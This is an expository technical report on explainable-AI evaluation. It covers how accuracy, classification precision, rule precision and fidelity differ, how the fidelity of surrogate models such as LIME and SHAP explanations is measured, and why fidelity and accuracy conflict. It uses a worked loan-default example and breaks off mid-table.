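# Precision and fidelity in explainable AI: what each measures and when improving one costs the other

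## What precision, accuracy and fidelity each compare

Explainable AI research tries to make the predictions of complex machine learning models understandable to people. Deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees often predict well, but they contain too many learned numbers for anyone to follow a decision by reading them. Researchers commonly either fit a much simpler model that imitates the complex one and study the imitation, or replace the complex model with a simple one.

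Either remedy leaves a simple model to evaluate. Accuracy and one kind of precision compare its predictions with actual outcomes, while fidelity compares them with the complex model's predictions. These scores can differ, and sometimes a change that raises one must lower another.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, complain that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations, and still had 41 groups after merging the metrics that work alike. "Precision" alone has three meanings that matter here, and one of them is a form of fidelity.

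### The black box, the interpretable model and the truth

For example, a bank may want to predict which loan applicants will default. The bank's information about an applicant (income, debts, payment history) is *x*, and the outcome is *y*, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The bank's complex model, *f*, predicts *y* from *x*. Here *f* is the black box, the model whose predictions somebody wants to explain or replace. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) applies the term to any model whose reasoning people cannot understand and whose output gives no clue to that reasoning.

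The simple model is *g*. It counts as interpretable if a person can read and follow it, which usually means it is a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree or a linear formula with few terms. *f*, *g* and *y* allow three comparisons.

| Comparison | What the score describes | Name of the score |
|---|---|---|
| *f* with *y* | how well the black box predicts | accuracy of *f* |
| *g* with *y* | how well the interpretable model predicts | accuracy of *g* |
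| *g* with *f* | how closely the interpretable model matches the black box | fidelity of *g* to *f* |

For a yes-or-no prediction on *n* cases, the simplest versions of the two scores are shares of agreement:

$$\text{accuracy}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = y_i]$$

$$\text{fidelity}(g, f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

The symbol **1**[...] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. The formulas differ in a single term. As Guidotti and colleagues put it, fidelity is the accuracy calculation with the black box's prediction standing in for the true value. (Other ways of scoring fidelity exist, and for lopsided data they can be better ones.)

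The bank can compute fidelity on the day the applications arrive, because it needs only the outputs of two models, but it can't compute accuracy until the loans have been repaid or defaulted on.

Craven and Shavlik reported all three comparisons in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, Trepan, queries a trained neural network and grows a decision tree from the classes the network assigns. On a heart-disease data set of 303 examples, the network classified 84.5% of the test cases correctly and the tree 81.8%, while the two agreed on 94.1%. On a set of 468 DNA sequences, the network was correct on 90.6% and the tree on 87.6%, but they agreed on 85.7%. The tree was therefore correct more often than it agreed with the network, because it correctly classified some sequences that the network got wrong.

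The fidelity formula measures only whether outputs agree, but some authors define fidelity more strictly. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines it as how well an explanation aligns with the internal workings of the model. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, likewise take it to mean that an explanation captures the model's decision process. A small tree might flag the same applicants as *f* by looking at their postcodes when *f* relies on their debts, and its fidelity by the formula would still be 100%. Below, "internal faithfulness" refers to the stricter property, and "fidelity" on its own means that the outputs match.

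### Explaining the black box or replacing it

An interpretable model *g* can be used either to explain a black box *f* or to replace it. A model used to explain *f* is called a surrogate. It is fitted to *f*'s outputs so that people can read roughly what *f* does, while *f* still makes the decisions. Alternatively, the bank can stop using *f* and use *g* to make the decisions instead. Guidotti and colleagues treat explaining a black box and designing a transparent model as separate problems.

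Which score matters depends on what the explanation is for. According to *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of an online textbook, accuracy is, as a rule of thumb, especially important when the explanation makes predictions in place of the model, but only fidelity is important when the goal is to explain what the black box does. If *f* is a bad model, a good surrogate for it will be wrong in the same places, and those errors should not count against the surrogate when its purpose is to explain *f*.

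The same solver can produce either a candidate replacement for a complex model or a surrogate for it, depending only on the label column in its data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that the exact solvers people already use to find optimal decision trees and rule lists could produce surrogates if the true labels, *y*, were replaced with the outputs, *f*(*x*), of the complex model (the "teacher").

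A model's score can depend a lot on what its predictions are compared with. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model, the surrogate, to the network's predictions and another directly to the costs. Because costs are amounts rather than classes, he scored every comparison by *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but 0.67 against the real costs, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the linear model fitted to the costs.

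Both linear models had the same form and the same inputs, but the surrogate, with a fidelity of 0.92, was the worse predictor by 0.11. These are single figures for one data set, with no spread over repeated runs, so the size of the gap deserves little weight. But one case is enough to show that a surrogate with high fidelity can predict worse than another model of the same form. A company that wanted a readable replacement for this network and chose the surrogate for its fidelity would have picked the wrong linear model. Reporting both scores guards against this mistake. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) treats each explanation as a model and scores it on both the teacher's predictions and the original labels.

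Explanations also differ in how much of *f* they cover. A global explanation describes how the black box behaves across all the applicants it might see. A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, often by describing what the black box does with similar cases. High fidelity around one case doesn't guarantee high fidelity overall. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the local method LIME, says that features that matter around one case may not matter globally, and vice versa.

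### Three meanings of "precision"

In the general debate about whether explainable models have to predict worse, "precision" often loosely means predictive performance. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, for example, says that models may have to "sacrifice precision for tractability and explanatory power". This usage has no specific formula, and other writers use different words for the same idea. Crook and colleagues prefer "performance" because accuracy is strictly only one of several performance metrics. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), a study of finance professionals, uses "accuracy" and defines it broadly enough to include a model's economic performance. This report uses "accuracy" for predictive performance in this general sense, and accuracy figures are the share of correct predictions unless the text names another measure.

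Classification precision has an exact definition. Of the cases that a model flags, it is the share that truly belong to the flagged class:

$$\text{classification precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

*TP* is the number of true positives, the flagged applicants who default, and *FP* is the number of false positives, the flagged applicants who would have repaid. In an invented example, the bank has 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom will default. Its black box flags 220 applicants, 160 of whom will default.

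| | Applicant defaults | Applicant repays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box flags | 160 (true flags) | 60 (false flags) | 220 |
| Black box clears | 40 (missed defaults) | 740 (correct clearances) | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The black box is right about 160 + 740 = 900 of the 1,000 applicants, so its accuracy is 90%. Its classification precision is 160/220, or 72.7%. Precision is lower because it leaves out the 740 correct clearances, which are most of the model's correct decisions.

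A model that flags very few applicants can easily have high classification precision. If it flagged only one, and happened to be right, its precision would be 100% even though it missed 199 defaults. Its accuracy would be 80.1%, barely above the 80% that the bank would get by clearing everybody. Precision is therefore usually reported with recall, the share of true defaulters that the model catches (160 of 200, or 80%, for the black box). According to Google's introductory material on classification, raising the threshold for a flag tends to remove false positives and add false negatives, so precision usually rises as recall falls.

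Rule precision belongs to a different comparison, although its formula looks similar. Many local explanations take the form of a rule, such as "if debts exceed half of income and the applicant missed two payments last year, then default". Of the cases that the rule covers, rule precision is the share to which the *black box* gives the prediction stated in the rule. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, write it for anchors, which are rules that mark out a box-shaped region *H* around the case *x* under explanation:

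$$\text{rule precision}(H) = \Pr\big[\, f(x') = f(x) \;\big|\; x' \in H \,\big]$$

Here *x′* is a random case inside the region, drawn from the population the bank actually sees. The formula does not include the true outcome *y*.

Suppose the rule about debts and missed payments covers 50 of the 1,000 applicants, and the black box flags 48 of the 50. Rule precision is then 96%. Suppose also that only 33 of the 50 default. Someone who read "96% precision" in the classification sense would conclude that nearly everyone who fits the rule defaults, when about a third repay. The rule closely matches what the black box predicts for these applicants, but those predictions are often wrong.

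This makes rule precision a local kind of fidelity. One can think of the rule as a small surrogate that predicts "default" for everyone it covers and makes no prediction for the other 950 applicants. Its simple fidelity, counted over the covered cases only, is exactly its rule precision. DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky and his co-authors work, lists a rule's precision in its online catalogue of metrics as one way to express the rule's fidelity. Dasgupta and colleagues reach the same conclusion from theory. They require of a faithful explanation that any other case to which it applies should receive the same prediction, a property they call sufficiency. For anchors, the measure of sufficiency is the same as precision.

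Accuracy, precision and recall can also be used to measure fidelity. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) computes all three for its rule sets, using the complex model's predictions as the labels, and reports the results as fidelity metrics, separately from its scores on the original labels. Conversely, the DFKI catalogue lists a per-class "fidelity" that can be computed against the true labels. It therefore helps to check which labels were used for a reported precision or fidelity score.

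### Trading fidelity for classification precision

The black box in the loan example makes 100 mistakes, 60 of them false flags. A surrogate could clear 30 of those 60 applicants and copy the black box on everyone else. It then flags 190 people, of whom 160 default, so its classification precision is 160/190, or 84.2%, well above the black box's 72.7%. It is right about 930 applicants, so its accuracy is 93%. But it disagrees with the black box on 30 applicants, so its fidelity is 97%.

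A surrogate that clears all 60 false flags has still higher precision and lower fidelity, because everyone it flags defaults but it disagrees with the black box on more applicants. The last row of the table below shows a surrogate that disagrees with the black box on 30 applicants, as the one that clears 30 false flags does, but it clears 30 *true* flags instead, which lowers its precision.

| Model | True flags | False flags | Classification precision | Accuracy | Fidelity |
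|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 160 | 60 | 72.7% | 90% | – |
| Surrogate that clears 30 false flags | 160 | 30 | 84.2% | 93% | 97% |
| Surrogate that clears all 60 false flags | 160 | 0 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Surrogate that clears 30 true flags | 130 | 60 | 68.4% | 87% | 97% |

Each false flag that the surrogate clears adds one agreement with the truth and removes one with the black box. If it clears *k* of them, its accuracy is (900 + *k*)/1,000 and its fidelity is (1,000 − *k*)/1,000, so each clearance raises accuracy and lowers fidelity by 0.1 percentage points. Its classification precision is 160/(220 − *k*), which rises faster with each clearance. The first 30 clearances add 11.5 percentage points, and the next 30 add 15.8.

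Giving up fidelity can therefore improve precision, but only in limited cases. The surrogate in the last row lost the same three points of fidelity and got worse on both precision and accuracy. Disagreeing with the black box raises classification precision only where the black box is wrong. Removing a false flag raises it, and flagging a missed default raises it by less. A surrogate that kept every flag and added all 40 missed defaults would reach 200/260, or 76.9%. The 97% fidelity score alone doesn't show whether the 30 disagreements fell on the black box's mistakes or on its correct predictions.

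A surrogate can clear wrongly flagged applicants by chance or by design. Ordinarily it learns from *f*'s outputs without access to *y*, so it cannot deliberately correct *f*'s mistakes. But if the false flags fall in small, irregular groups of applicants that the black box has learned to flag for no good reason, a small tree may be too coarse to reproduce those flags. Alternatively, the designer may deliberately improve accuracy by fitting the surrogate partly to the true outcomes. The numbers in the table are the same in either case, but only the designer's version gives a reason to expect the improvement on new applicants. The general limits on being both faithful and accurate need a separate derivation.

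Whether the exchange is a good one depends on the job. A bank looking to replace the black box should welcome the surrogate that clears all 60. It beats the black box on accuracy and classification precision, misses no additional defaults, and can be read by a person. The missing six points of fidelity do no harm, because the surrogate disagrees with the black box only where the black box was wrong.

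The same model is a poor choice for explaining the black box in the cases where an explanation matters most. The bank turned down 60 applicants who would have repaid. If one of them demands a reason, the surrogate can't provide it, because it predicts that the bank approved the loan. An auditor who wants to find out where the black box goes wrong has the same problem, because the surrogate doesn't reproduce those errors. A less accurate surrogate that reproduced the false flags would be more useful to her, because she could see which conditions trigger them.

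The 94% also makes this surrogate look somewhat better than it is, because most of the agreement comes from the 780 applicants whom both models clear. Of the 220 whom the black box flags, the surrogate also flags 160, or 72.7%.

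## How fidelity is measured

In the loan example, the black box clears 780 of the 1,000 applicants, so a surrogate that clears everyone has a fidelity of 78%, even though it does not explain why the bank turns anyone down. A fidelity score therefore means little without knowing what a useless surrogate would score on the same cases. The score also depends on the formula and on which cases the evaluator chose.

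### Label agreement and its baselines

When one class is much more common than the other, it dominates the simple fidelity score, or label agreement. Per-class fidelity keeps the classes apart. For a class *c*, it takes the cases that the black box puts in *c* and gives the share that the surrogate puts there too:

$$\text{fidelity}_c(g, f) = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = c]\;\mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = c]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = c]}$$

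The surrogate that never flags anyone scores 100% on the applicants the black box clears and 0% on those it flags. An evaluator needs both scores, because a surrogate that flagged everyone would score 100% on the second group. Per-class scores have larger margins of error than overall fidelity because each is based on fewer cases. The surrogate that clears all 60 false flags has an overall fidelity of 94% and scores 72.7% on the applicants the black box flags. If the 1,000 applicants are a random sample, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points for the overall figure and about six points for the per-class score, which covers only 220 people.

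Some measures fold the two classes into one number. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, note that researchers usually measure the agreement between a surrogate and a black box with the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with the black box's flags standing in for the true labels. Cohen's kappa instead subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

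$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

*A* is the label agreement. *A*<sub>chance</sub> is the agreement expected if both models kept their flagging rates but flagged cases at random.

| Model compared with the black box | Label agreement | On flagged applicants | On cleared applicants | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate that clears 30 false flags | 97% | 86.4% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
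| Surrogate that clears all 60 false flags | 94% | 72.7% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated model with 90% accuracy | 82% | 59.1% | 88.5% | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Surrogate that never flags anyone | 78% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The unrelated model also predicts defaults but was not fitted to the black box. Like the black box, it flags 220 applicants and is correct for 90% of all applicants, and the two models' errors are independent. Both models are therefore correct for 81% of applicants (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong for 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Because there are only two possible labels, the models make the same prediction when both are wrong, so they agree on 82% of applicants.

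The surrogate that never flags anyone scores low on F1 and kappa, but the unrelated model still gets a kappa of 0.48. This is because kappa corrects for how often each model flags people, but not for the fact that two good predictors will often agree because they are both right.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in knowledge distillation, where a small "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Its example has three independently trained models that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of test cases. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of cases, because they can both be right on at most 55% and make the same mistake on at most 5%. The 75% model must agree with the 95% model on at least 70%, because the two models' errors can cover at most 30% of cases. Judged by agreement alone,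 the 75% model looks like the better copy of the 95% model, even though neither was trained to copy it.

To test whether a student model has copied its teacher, researchers can use a control. They distil a second student from an independent teacher by the same procedure, then compare both students with the original teacher. If the second student agrees with that teacher about as often as the first does, the agreement comes from both students having learned the task well. Only the amount by which the first student's agreement exceeds the second's is evidence of copying.

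The bank could do the same by training a second black box and fitting a second surrogate to it. Suppose the bank's first surrogate agrees with the original black box on 94% of applicants. If the second surrogate, which was fitted without the original's outputs, agrees with the original on 91%, only three percentage points of the first surrogate's agreement are specific to the original black box. If the second surrogate agrees on only 82%, the difference is twelve points.

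If the difference is small, the 94% can't be treated as proof that the surrogate captured anything specific to the original black box. The surrogate may still be a good explanation, because two black boxes trained on the same loan records may flag nearly the same people on nearly the same grounds, and a surrogate of either would then describe both. The control also requires a second black box, which an outside auditor who can only query the bank's model may have no way to train.

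### Comparing probabilities and amounts

Most classifiers output probabilities, but label agreement doesn't measure how close the surrogate's probabilities are to the black box's. Suppose the bank flags anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeds 50%, and the black box gives an applicant 51%. A surrogate that gives him 95% agrees on the label, while one that gives him 49% disagrees, even though 49% is far closer to 51%.

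Stanton and colleagues therefore report a second measure beside label agreement, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's predicted probabilities to the student's. For a black box and a surrogate it is

$$\text{KL fidelity loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c} p_f(c \mid x_i)\,\log\frac{p_f(c \mid x_i)}{p_g(c \mid x_i)}$$

where *p<sub>f</sub>* and *p<sub>g</sub>* are the probabilities that the two models give to class *c*. It is zero when the probabilities match exactly and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the applicant at 51% contributes 0.80 under the surrogate that gives him 95% and only 0.0008 under the one that gives him 49%.

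KL divergence has its own drawbacks. It isn't symmetric, so if the black box gives 95% and the surrogate 51%, the divergence is 0.48, but swapping the two probabilities raises it to 0.80. It also has no upper limit. If a rule list outputs only labels, treated as probabilities of 0 and 1, its divergence is infinite whenever the black box gives any chance to an outcome the list excludes. Many small differences can also produce the same average as a few very large ones, so a KL score doesn't show how many decisions would change and is better used alongside label agreement than in place of it.

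When the black box predicts an amount, such as the expected loss on a loan, the usual measure is *R*², as in Eshbaugh's experiment with insurance costs. Its fidelity version is

$$R^2(g, f) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar f\,\big)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of the black box's predictions. Always guessing that average is the built-in baseline, and a surrogate that does worse scores below 0. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, count the remainder, the share of variance that the surrogate leaves unexplained, among the common measures of disagreement.

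*R*² depends on how much the black box's predictions vary as well as on the surrogate's error. If a surrogate's typical error is €200 and the black box's predicted losses have a standard deviation of €2,000, *R*² is 0.99. Among small loans, where the predictions have a standard deviation of only €400, the same €200 error gives an *R*² of 0.75.

The DFKI catalogue also lists mean squared error and Pearson correlation. Mean squared error is in squared units and isn't scaled by the spread of the predictions, but a reader has to know what counts as a large loss to interpret it. Correlation can hide a systematic error. A surrogate that halves every loss the black box predicts has a correlation of 1 with the black box, but an *R*² of at most 0.75.

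### How LIME fits and scores a local explanation

All these scores are averages over a set of cases. Evaluating LIME, the local method mentioned earlier, requires a score for how well a simple model matches the black box around one case. For tabular data, Amparore and colleagues describe the following procedure for an applicant *x*.

1. LIME creates many synthetic applicants by adding random noise to *x*. The noise for each numerical feature follows a normal distribution scaled to that feature's variation in the training data. For a categorical feature, such as type of employment, LIME can draw values at the frequencies in the data.
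2. It obtains the black box's prediction *f*(*z*) for every synthetic applicant *z*.
3. It gives each synthetic applicant a weight that shrinks with distance from *x*.
4. It fits a linear model *g* to the black box's predictions by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients. Close applicants count for more in the fit.
5. It repeats such fits with different sets of features to pick the *K* features to keep, where the user sets *K*. The coefficients of those features are the explanation.

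The quantity that the fit makes small is a weighted squared error:

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,z)^2}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

Here *d* is the straight-line distance, and *γ* sets how fast the weights fall with distance. By default, *γ* is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. A low loss means high local fidelity.

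With four features, each measured in standard deviations, *γ* is 1.5. A synthetic applicant one standard deviation from *x* gets a weight of 0.64, and one three standard deviations away gets 0.02. Because all four features have noise, a typical synthetic applicant is about two standard deviations from *x* and gets a weight of 0.17. The "local" neighbourhood can therefore include applicants who are quite unlike the one who wants an explanation.

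The width of the neighbourhood can change the explanation. Suppose the black box's predicted risk jumps once debts exceed half of income, and the applicant's debts are at 30%. In a narrow neighbourhood, no synthetic applicant crosses that threshold, so debts get a coefficient near zero, while in a wide one many cross it and debts look important. Both linear models may fit their own neighbourhoods well, so a user who sees only a high local fidelity score can't tell whether the explanation covers small changes to the applicant's data or large ones.

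Amparore and colleagues score local fidelity on the kind of synthetic neighbourhood that LIME uses. They point out that this favours LIME, because its coefficients are fitted to such a neighbourhood. The bias matters in comparisons with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing the gains of cooperation. SHAP measures a feature's importance by comparing the applicant's value with background values, such as the average of the data set. It never fits a model to LIME's neighbourhood, so a low score there may reflect a difference in what the two methods measure more than a worse explanation.

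They propose a further measure, local concordance, which compares the two models on the applicant herself, after the explanation has shed all but its *K* features:

$$\text{local concordance} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - |f(x) - g(x)|\big)$$

Suppose the black box gives an applicant a 70% risk. SHAP's contributions add up to exactly 70% if the user keeps all of them, but the three largest might add up to only 45%. Local concordance is then 0.75, and the shortened explanation falls below the 50% threshold, so it explains an approval when the bank refused the loan. LIME's explanation is not guaranteed to match the black box at *x* even with every feature included.

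LIME's explanations also vary by chance, because it draws new synthetic applicants on every run. Amparore and colleagues measure this variation by explaining the same case repeatedly and comparing the sets of features selected. They divide the number of features that two sets share by the number that appear in either. If one run picks income, debts and missed payments, and another picks income, debts and postcode, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Both runs could have the same local fidelity, even though the applicant would see missed payments given as a factor in one explanation and her postcode in the other.

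### Which cases to score on

An evaluator should at least score a surrogate on cases that were not used to fit it. A large enough decision tree can memorise the black box's output for every applicant in its training data and still predict that output poorly for new applicants.

The right test cases depend on the question. Measuring fidelity doesn't require true outcomes, so the evaluator can invent as many applicants as she likes and query the black box about them. This helps her test types of applicant who rarely appear in the records. But some invented applicants can't exist, such as one who has never borrowed and has missed six repayments. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* that common explanation methods force models to evaluate such unrealistic combinations. The black box had no such cases in its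 training data, so its output for them may be arbitrary. A surrogate's fidelity score can then fall because it fails to reproduce that output, or rise because it matches the black box on many applicants who could never exist.

Fidelity on real cases can change too, as the population changes. Suppose the 60 applicants on whom the bank's surrogate disagrees with the black box are all self-employed. If the bank gets twice as many applicants like them next year, in place of applicants on whom the models agree, fidelity drops from 94% to 88%, though neither model has changed.

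Dasgupta and colleagues showed that such a change can even reverse the ranking of explanation methods. They randomly split test cases from the Adult data set, which records whether people earn more than $50,000, into two groups. Low earners had a 75% chance of being put in the first group and high earners a 25% chance. For each group they measured consistency, the probability that two cases with the same explanation also get the same prediction from the black box. Anchors, which produces rules of the kind described earlier, had the highest consistency in the first group, at 0.934. SHAP had the highest in the second, at 0.885.

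Some of the difference between the groups may be the baseline effect, since most people in the first group were low earners and their predictions were probably more uniform. But more uniform predictions would tend to raise every method's score, so this doesn't readily explain why the methods' ranking changed. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy an explanation method without checking it on the population where it will be used. For an auditor reviewing last year's refusals, that population is last year's applicants. A bank that plans to attach explanations to future decisions has to guess who will apply next year, and should probably report fidelity for several plausible mixes of applicants.

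### Whether matching outputs implies matching reasons

A surrogate can do well on every measure described so far and still give the wrong reasons, like the tree that matches the black box on the bank's applicants by looking at postcodes instead of debts. Bonasera and Carrizosa call agreement between outputs "external fidelity". Their term for internal faithfulness is "internal fidelity", which they describe as notably hard to assess.

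One general approach is to rank the features by their importance in each model and compare the rankings, often with Kendall's *τ*. This is the number of feature pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If the black box ranks debts, missed payments, income and postcode in that order, and the tree moves postcode to the top, then three of the six pairs keep their order and three reverse. *τ* is therefore 0, about what two unrelated rankings would give.

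Bonasera and Carrizosa compared the models' structures more directly. Their black boxes were random forests, each combining the predictions of 500 small decision trees, and their surrogates were short lists of rules that four methods extracted from the forests. They counted a tree as represented if the list contained at least one of its conditions, with the same feature and the same cut-off. They averaged the results over 14 classification and 22 regression data sets.

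| Extraction method | Classification: cases in disagreement | Classification: trees represented | Regression: squared disagreement | Regression: trees represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 5.4% | 6.4% | 0.092 | 30.7% |
| RuleFit | 9.7% | 17.8% | 0.047 | 60.7% |
| Method of Bonasera and Carrizosa | 10.7% | 35.5% | 0.047 | 73.1% |
| NodeHarvest | 17.9% | 11.2% | 0.065 | 51.4% |

In regression, the methods whose outputs agree most with the forests' also represent the most trees, and SIRUS comes last on both measures. In classification, SIRUS matches the forests' outputs best by a wide margin but represents the fewest trees, so choosing a rule extractor by label agreement would select the one that is least internally faithful by this measure.

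This is only suggestive evidence against relying on output agreement. The comparison covers only four methods, and the inventors of the top-scoring method devised the measure. SIRUS also restricts its cut-offs to a few quantiles of each feature, which may prevent exact matches with trees that split at nearly the same point. On another internal measure, the overlap between the features in the rules and the forest's most important features, SIRUS came first in classification with an F1 of 0.571, just ahead of the inventors' method at 0.546. Whether SIRUS counts as faithful therefore depends on which internal measure one trusts.

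In a larger comparison, Saves and colleagues found that surrogates with similar predictions also tended to have similar explanations. Their black box was a simulation of residential segregation in which agents move house when too many neighbours differ from them. They fitted 16 kinds of surrogate to its results, from linear regression to neural networks, and computed SHAP explanations for each. For every pair of surrogates, they compared the predictions and the explanations, using several measures of similarity for each, including Cohen's kappa for predicted classes. The correlations between prediction similarity and explanation similarity ranged from 0.27 to 0.92, and the correlation was around 0.85 when they measured both kinds of similarity by ordinary correlation.

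Saves and colleagues see this as a reason for trust, because many different surrogates that converge on the same predictions and explanations are unlikely to all share the same artefact. But they compared the surrogates only with each other. They never computed SHAP values for the simulation itself, because a single run can take up to 30 minutes and SHAP needs thousands of evaluations for each case. The surrogates' explanations could match and still be wrong about the simulation in the same way, particularly since the surrogates were all trained on the same 50 input settings. The surrogates also split into two clusters with different patterns of feature importance, and Saves and colleagues concede that their explanations mostly "characterize the surrogate rather than the underlying Schelling model".

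A more basic reason to expect the correlation is that the general version of SHAP calculates its values from a model's outputs alone. It replaces some features with background values and records how the prediction changes. Two models that give the same output for every possible input must therefore get the same SHAP values, given the same background data, however differently they compute those outputs. This makes a SHAP comparison closer to a test of output agreement over a wider set of inputs, many of them artificial. It would still catch the postcode tree, because changing an applicant's debts would change the black box's prediction but not the tree's. But it can't show that two models reach the same outputs by the same steps, which the stricter definitions of internal faithfulness require.

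### Testing the metrics against known answers

Uncertainty about internal faithfulness has led some researchers to test the metrics themselves on models whose correct explanation they already know. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) did this for metrics that score feature importances. These metrics change the inputs that an explanation marks as important and record how much the black box's output changes. If an explanation attributes 30 points of an applicant's 70% risk to debts, resetting the debts to a neutral value should lower the risk by about 30 points. A drop of only five points counts against the explanation.

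Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested four fidelity metrics on decision trees trained on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. A decision tree's prediction depends only on the pixels it tests between the root and a leaf, so they took those pixels, weighted by the tree's splitting criterion, as the true explanation. A sound metric should have given these explanations a perfect score, but none of the four did, and the best was 30% off. Changing part of an image can produce a picture unlike anything in the training data. A plain background reduces that risk, so they used one set of images with plain black backgrounds and another with textured backgrounds.

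They conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use. This is a serious warning, but it may overstate how badly the metrics fail. The path through a tree does show which pixels the tree used, but the weights assigned to those pixels are more debatable. They reflect how much each split helped during training, which may differ from how much changing that pixel would move the prediction for a particular image. Some of the 30% error could therefore come from the reference explanations rather than the metrics. These explanations also consist of a few scattered pixels, unlike the compact regions that researchers usually get from image-recognition networks, so the size of the error may not carry over to those networks.

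Dasgupta and colleagues ran a similar check on their estimate of consistency. They used decision trees as both the black box and the explanation, so they knew the true consistency was 100%. For a tree with 64 leaves, a small sample of cases was enough to recover it. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 90% only after 4,300 cases. The larger tree needed more cases because the method compares predictions between cases with the same explanation, and such matches are rare when there are many possible explanations.

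One explainer highlighted every word of a film review. This is perfectly consistent by definition, because reviews with identical words get identical predictions. Yet its estimated consistency was 0, since no explanation ever repeated. SHAP is also perfectly consistent in theory, but its raw values scored only 0.02 on the Adult data. Rounding the values coarsely, so that more cases shared an explanation, raised the score to 0.95, while keeping only the ranking of the features gave 0.15.

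The same estimates did rank some explainers sensibly. For a linear model of film reviews, an explainer that used the model's coefficients to highlight the most influential word scored 0.69. Anchors, which used only the model's outputs, scored 0.54, and an explainer that always highlighted the first word scored 0.37. However, about half of the best explainer's explanations were unique, and the estimate counts each unique explanation as a failure. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore report the share of unique explanations beside each score, so that readers can distinguish explanations that failed the test from those that the sample was too small to test.

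## Why a surrogate cannot always be both faithful and accurate

In the 1990s, researchers in rule extraction tried to turn trained neural networks into readable lists of if-then rules. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed judging such rules by four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Fidelity and accuracy are the scores defined earlier, with the network as the black box. Consistency is whether rules extracted after separate training sessions classify new cases the same way. (Dasgupta and colleagues use the word for a different property.) Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow the rules, and researchers usually measure it by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

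*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, still lists these four criteria, along with the share of cases that the rules cover.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. An algorithm he had published with two colleagues in 2003 produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy in another. The four criteria gave no reason to prefer either configuration.

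### Where the conflict comes from

Zhou's argument has four steps:

1. The black box gets some cases wrong. The bank's black box misjudges 100 of its 1,000 applicants.
2. In each of those cases, the black box's answer differs from the true outcome. A surrogate gives only one answer, so it can match at most one of the two.
3. If the surrogate copies the black box, it gains fidelity and loses accuracy. If it gives the true outcome, it gains accuracy and loses fidelity.
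4. So no surrogate can score 100% on both unless the black box makes no mistakes.

These steps are hard to dispute as long as the evaluator computes both scores on the same cases. But the conclusion applies only to the applicants whom the black box misjudges. For the 900 it judges correctly, copying it raises both scores. And although the surrogate can't score perfectly on both measures, it may still score high on both.

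### How far the two scores can differ

Let *r* be the share of all cases where the black box is right and the surrogate disagrees with it, and let *w* be the share where the black box is wrong and the surrogate disagrees. With two classes, a surrogate that disagrees with a right answer must be wrong, and one that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right. If *a* is the black box's accuracy, every case falls into one of four groups:

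| | Surrogate agrees with the black box | Surrogate disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Black box is right | *a* − *r* (both right) | *r* (surrogate wrong) |
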